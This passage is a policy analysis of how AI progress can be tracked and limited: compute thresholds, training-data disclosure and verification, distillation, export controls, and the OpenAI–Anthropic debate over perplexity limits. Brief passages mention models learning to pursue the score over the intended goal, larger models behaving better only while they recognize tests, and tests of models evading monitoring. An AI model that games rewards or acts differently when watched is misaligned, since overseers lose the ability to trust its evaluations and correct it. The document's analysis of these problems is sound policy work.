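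Suppose the largest developer trains with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a small company trains with 10^24, and a dangerous capability requires 10^25. If methods become ten times as efficient, the small company can reach the capability. But the largest developer's run is now equivalent to 5 × 10^27 FLOP under the old methods, so that developer is still 500 times ahead and is likely to discover the next dangerous capability first. Once the required compute has fallen 500-fold, the small company, still training with 10^24 FLOP, can reach anything the largest developer could just barely reach before. That takes 5.7 years if efficiency improves 3× a year, and 2.7 years if it improves 10× a year.

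Governments can use the time in between to prepare defenses if the leading developers test their models and share what they find. A threshold that covers those developers can give governments warning of a capability, but can't stop it from spreading.

The warning time could be much shorter than in the example, because followers' budgets also grow, distillation helps followers more than leaders, and open models are already only about four months behind closed ones. However, methods that give larger gains at larger scale would widen the gap.

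### Revising the number

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will advise the legislature every year on whether and how to update SB 53's definitions. The AI Act goes further and lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold directly to account for better algorithms and hardware.

Officials who want a compute threshold to keep up with the leading models need to know how much compute those models used. Outside estimates can be very rough, but developers have the figures and regulators can ask for them. The EU's AI Office can send legally binding requests for information, and did so for the first time on August 29, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

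To keep a compute threshold at a fixed level of danger, officials would need to know how fast the training compute required for a specific dangerous capability is falling, and no such measurement exists. General estimates of software progress are a poor substitute because rates vary so much between capabilities. Officials could instead look for the model with the least training compute that has the capability and set the threshold below it. This would require a reliable test of the capability and compute figures for small models, whose developers the law doesn't yet cover.

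### Lower and relative thresholds

Lawmakers could allow for future progress by setting a lower threshold from the start. Dividing a threshold of 10^26 FLOP by 1,000 would allow for three years of progress at 10× a year. But a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $200,000 at the prices used above, so the law would cover many startups and university groups.

Even much smaller reductions are controversial. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25, saying it could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The objection is weaker if the lower threshold brings only light duties, as the EU's 10^23 threshold does. To choose sensibly, lawmakers need to know how many models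 each possible threshold would cover, but Epoch AI's data provide only a partial count.

Hooker recommends thresholds that move with the models being trained, for example by covering a top percentile. A simpler version would cover any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. If Grok 4 is the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers couldn't calculate such a threshold themselves because it depends on their competitors' undisclosed training runs, so a regulator would have to collect the figures and publish the threshold.

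A relative threshold works for monitoring the leaders but not for detecting a fixed level of danger. Frontier compute grows fivefold a year, so a record-setting model falls below a tenth of the frontier in about 17 months, even though it is as capable as before.

Heim and Koessler also discuss effective compute as an alternative. A threshold set in effective compute would automatically correspond to fewer raw operations as methods improved. A company can compare new models with its own older ones, as Anthropic did under its 2025 safety policy. But a regulator would have to compare different companies' secret methods with a common reference, and there is no accepted way to do that.

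### Adding other triggers

Revenue is easy to measure because companies already keep accounts, and a revenue threshold doesn't become outdated as algorithms improve. But California and New York use revenue in addition to the compute threshold, not as an alternative to it. The revenue condition spares smaller companies some duties, but it can't extend the rules to a model trained with less than 10^26 operations. It therefore doesn't stop the compute threshold from becoming outdated as training becomes more efficient.

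New York's original minimum training cost of $100 million would have shrunk the law's coverage over time. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $210 million at $3 per chip-hour. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, that cost will fall below $100 million in less than two years, and the original law would then have exempted models just above its own compute threshold.

A trigger based on research spending could help if it also applied to companies below the compute threshold. It would keep a large developer covered even when its newest model needed less training compute than its last, and it would count the experiments that now use much of developers' compute. Company accounts contain most of the necessary figures, but regulators would need common rules for dividing shared costs, such as the cost of Google's chips.

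California may start collecting part of this information. In November 2026 a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The legislature would have to approve the recommendation first.

A threshold based on spending would miss a small company that cheaply reproduces a dangerous capability. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* describes an earlier report, commissioned by Newsom, that proposed also considering benchmark results and a model's effects after release, such as its number of commercial users. A company can count users when it runs the model itself, but not when anyone can download a copy. Tests of a model's abilities would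 still work as training gets cheaper, though regulators would need a way to learn which small models to test.

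## Rules on data, research and capability

Compute thresholds don't account for better data, better methods or distillation, so governments and companies have also proposed rules that cover them directly. Such rules work only if someone can measure what they restrict and check the result.

### Disclosure laws for training data

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. Developers name the large public datasets they used and state whether they licensed data, collected it from users or generated it with another model. They also list the web domains from which they took the most content. Most companies must list the top 10% of domains, while small ones can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains,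 whichever is fewer.

The template records dataset size only as a range. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle range covers a 10,000-fold difference, and models trained on 15 trillion and 40 trillion tokens both fall in the top one.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, applies to generative AI systems offered to people in the state. Developers must describe the sources of their datasets and the number and type of data points, and say whether the data include copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. They can give the number as a range. OpenAI and Anthropic have complied with short statements that describe broad kinds of sources. xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

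Both laws are more useful for copyright and privacy than for tracking capabilities. A newspaper that finds its domain on a European list can complain or ask for payment without knowing how many tokens the developer took. An analyst trying to explain a model's performance would need the number of unique tokens, the number of epochs and some measure of quality, and neither law requires developers to disclose these. Enforcement is also limited. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, but the Act's preamble says the office won't review the training data work by work, and AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own.

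### Proving which data a model learned from

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a stronger check. The developer gives a verifier the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training. The developer also commits in advance to the random numbers that training will use, so it can't choose them later to fit a false account. The verifier then picks two checkpoints, repeats the training between them and sees whether the result is close to the second.

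A further test relies on models briefly fitting text they have just trained on unusually well. If the developer trained on a passage just before a checkpoint, the loss on that passage should be lower at that checkpoint than at others. In experiments with small language models, these tests caught many kinds of false claims.

Small additions of secret data are harder to catch. Suppose a training run has 1,000 stretches, the developer has falsified ten, and the verifier repeats ten chosen at random. The verifier has only about a 10% chance of picking a falsified one. Repeating more stretches improves the odds, but repeating all of them takes as much compute as the original training run.

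The verifier also needs access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Without that access, outsiders can try to infer whether a model was trained on a given passage from the probabilities it assigns to the text. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that such methods mostly did little better than guessing. One reason is that large models are trained on most passages only once or a few times.

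### What outsiders can detect of distillation

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models.

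The company that runs the teacher model is best placed to detect distillation, because it can see which accounts send large numbers of similar requests. But a useful dataset can be small. DeepSeek used about 800,000 answers to distill R1. A rival could collect that many through 1,000 accounts by requesting only 800 from each, which a busy customer might do anyway. The company's records also don't show what anyone did with the answers. Evidence from the student model is ambiguous too, because chatbot answers are now common on the web and a developer may have collected them there.

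Measuring how much distillation helped is harder still. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites a US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. But this estimate covers much more than distillation, because followers can also copy methods that American companies have shown to work, buy the same training environments more cheaply, read researchers' blog posts or steal secrets.

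A delay in public releases would be easier to enforce than a ban on distillation. ChinaTalk suggests that if American companies held back their models for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Checking compliance would mostly require knowing when training finished and when the company released the model.

### Restricting methods

China has proposed controlling the export of AI methods. Its October 2026 draft lists 23 technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but doesn't cover foreigners' access through a website, app or programming interface. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. Until the final list takes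 effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

When a rule lists technologies by name, officials don't have to measure how much compute each one saves. They can check a sales contract or an overseas deployment against the list. Stopping a researcher from explaining a method to a colleague abroad is much harder. The exemption for published work is sensible because nobody can take back a paper once it is out, but it leaves many of the methods that developers use outside the controls. Foreign companies could also distill a restricted model through its public interface.

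*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposed by MIRI, would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the estimated training compute of Grok 4. MIRI assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, which would steadily weaken the cap, so the treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms. As Forethought notes, MIRI does this despite calling such a ban "controversial and normally a bad idea."

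Forethought replies that the cap would last longer than this calculation implies, because methods that work better at larger scale would stop yielding larger gains once training runs stopped growing. The next table applies three rates from earlier sections to the treaty's cap.

| Basis for the rate of progress | Rate per year | Compute that a 10^24 FLOP run would be worth after five years, with today's methods |
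|---|---|---|
| The treaty's assumption | 3× | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| The same rate without the estimated 1.6× from larger runs | 1.9× | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Patel and Han's experiment at a fixed 10^19 FLOP | 1.57× | 9.5 × 10^24 |

At the treaty's assumed rate, developers could approach Grok 4's level within about six years without breaking the cap. At the lowest rate, it would take about 14 years.

The lowest rate is probably too optimistic for the treaty, because Patel and Han left post-training out of their experiment. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning also depends on scale, partly because small models stop improving sooner, but it has no conclusive evidence. Unless the treaty prevented it, developers could also distill from existing models trained with hundreds of times more compute than the cap. The rate that matters for the cap is therefore closer to the rate of catch-up progress, which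 is usually faster.

Inspectors would also find a research ban much harder to enforce than a compute cap. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took three days on eight old chips, which would fit in an office. Scale dependence would make secret research of this size less dangerous, because the most valuable methods might show little benefit in small tests. By preventing larger tests, the cap would hinder some of the research that the ban is meant to stop.

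The same reasoning works against plans to slow research while compute keeps growing. *AI 2040*, a proposal that Forethought discusses, would let the largest training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while holding back better algorithms. If a new method's advantage grew with compute as fast as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, a 1.5× gain at 10^26 FLOP would become about 140× at 10^32. Researchers would then be much more likely to notice the method, even in a careless version. The extrapolation is speculative, and Forethought treats the history of scale-dependent methods as only moderate evidence that such plans would fail.

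### Limits on perplexity

A rule can also limit the model itself, regardless of how the developer made it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 22, 2026 essay, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they had reached specific milestones in understanding and monitoring their models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

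Pachocki gives the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss. OpenAI measures it on its internal code, which it keeps out of the training data.

| Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A later model that began producing major new results in mathematics |
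| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further "transformative capabilities," which he can't predict |

Loss falls when a developer uses more compute, finds a better method or improves its data, so a regulator that limits loss doesn't have to measure how much each contributed. The limit also wouldn't weaken as training became cheaper. For this reason, Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, calls perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute, in a comment quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Developers could apply the limit before training, since scaling laws let them forecast the loss.

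However, nobody knows how to tell how dangerous a model is from its loss. Pachocki says it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He also points out that the lowest possible loss is unknown, and that small improvements may matter more as models approach it. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the avoidable loss if the minimum for OpenAI's code is 0.3, but 38% if the minimum is 0.6.

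### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool but an incomplete basis for a limit. His main objection is that loss misses reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures he used, including scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

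| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

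OpenAI's longer record supports Kaplan's objection. Zvi notes that GPT-5.2's loss was about the same as GPT-4's almost three years earlier, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Loss began falling quickly again with GPT-5.3. Some of this pattern could come from how loss was measured, since OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and used a fairly small test set.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous because badly designed tasks can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the intended goal. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports some evidence that larger pretrained models behave better. Anthropic's automated misalignment score was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, its smallest recent model, and 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. But larger models are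 better at recognizing tests, so they may behave better only while Anthropic is testing them. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretraining makes models harder to monitor, because they can do more reasoning without writing it down.

Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a pretraining limit could also give developers time to find better training methods. If the limit later rose, progress might jump.

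These objections rule out a limit on loss alone, but OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Kaplan would use a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking compute alone would also have missed much of the recent progress. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If that figure covers every stage the laws count, those models fall below the threshold used by California, New York and Illinois.

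### Gaming and coverage

Companies usually want their models to score well, but a limit on capability would give them a reason to score badly. They could easily raise a model's loss per token by changing the tokenizer. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.80 with a tokenizer that produces 0.25 tokens per byte. With longer tokens, at 0.20 tokens per byte, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss of 1.00, because each token would contain more text to predict. Developers could also move useful training data from pretraining to a later stage, which would make the base model look weaker.

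Measuring loss per byte removes the tokenizer problem, and testing every model on the same text makes comparison easier. Microsoft has shown that this is possible. According to Zvi, it tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's dataset, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But the dataset has to stay secret to prevent anyone from training on it, so outsiders can't check the published figures. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

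Benchmarks measure useful abilities more directly but become less useful as models improve. Understanding AI reports MMLU scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. A limit based on MMLU could no longer distinguish the leading models. Harder tests solve this for a while, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

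No set of tests covers everything a model can do. A low loss on software code is weak evidence of ability in biology, and a model with a dangerous specialty can still get an ordinary score on a combined index. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recommends several separate measures, evaluators with different incentives, and expiry dates that force regulators to check whether a test still works. This would make the tests harder to game, but a regulator would still have to decide what to do when the measures disagree, as they do for GPT-4.5 and o3.

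### The figures developers could publish

Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't show why progress was speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues therefore list the figures they would like AI companies to publish:

| Quantity | What is known now | What companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 1.5× to 10× a year | Training compute of models since 2024, and efficiency at several scales |
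| Research staff | Total headcount, growing about 2–3× a year | Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority |
| Compute for experiments | A few estimates of its share of research compute | Spending over time and by research area |
| Compute for AI systems doing research | Almost nothing | Spending over time and by research area |
| Total research spending | Estimates of compute spending for some companies | Annual totals, with an index of input prices |
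| Training data | Very little | Spending on data |
| Post-training | Few published scaling laws | Compute used for post-training |

Cunningham and colleagues need the breakdown of spending because they calculate growth in research effort as an average of each input's growth, weighted by its share of the budget. Suppose a company spends 30% on staff, 60% on experiments and 10% on running AI researchers, and these inputs grow 2.5-fold, 3.3-fold and tenfold a year. Averaging the logarithms gives growth of about 3.4× a year. If AI researchers took 30% of the budget and experiments 40%, growth would be 4.2×. With software improving 3× a year, the return to research would be 0.90 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. An outsider who knew only the total budget couldn't tell which case applied.

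They also want to know how easily companies could replace researchers with compute. The best test would be to give research teams random amounts of each, but that would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Some of these figures reveal little to competitors. Total research spending, for example, doesn't disclose a company's methods, and financial auditors can check it. Efficiency is harder to report and check. A company could train models at several scales with its newest method and a fixed older one, then publish only the ratio of the compute each needed to reach the same performance. This would keep the new method secret, but a badly tuned old method would exaggerate the gain, so someone would have to inspect both.

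Outside evaluators working inside companies could do this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations monitor these figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants federal law to require such evaluators, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

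Outside reviewers with access still can't always publish what they see. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on redacted material. It also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers can't judge for themselves.
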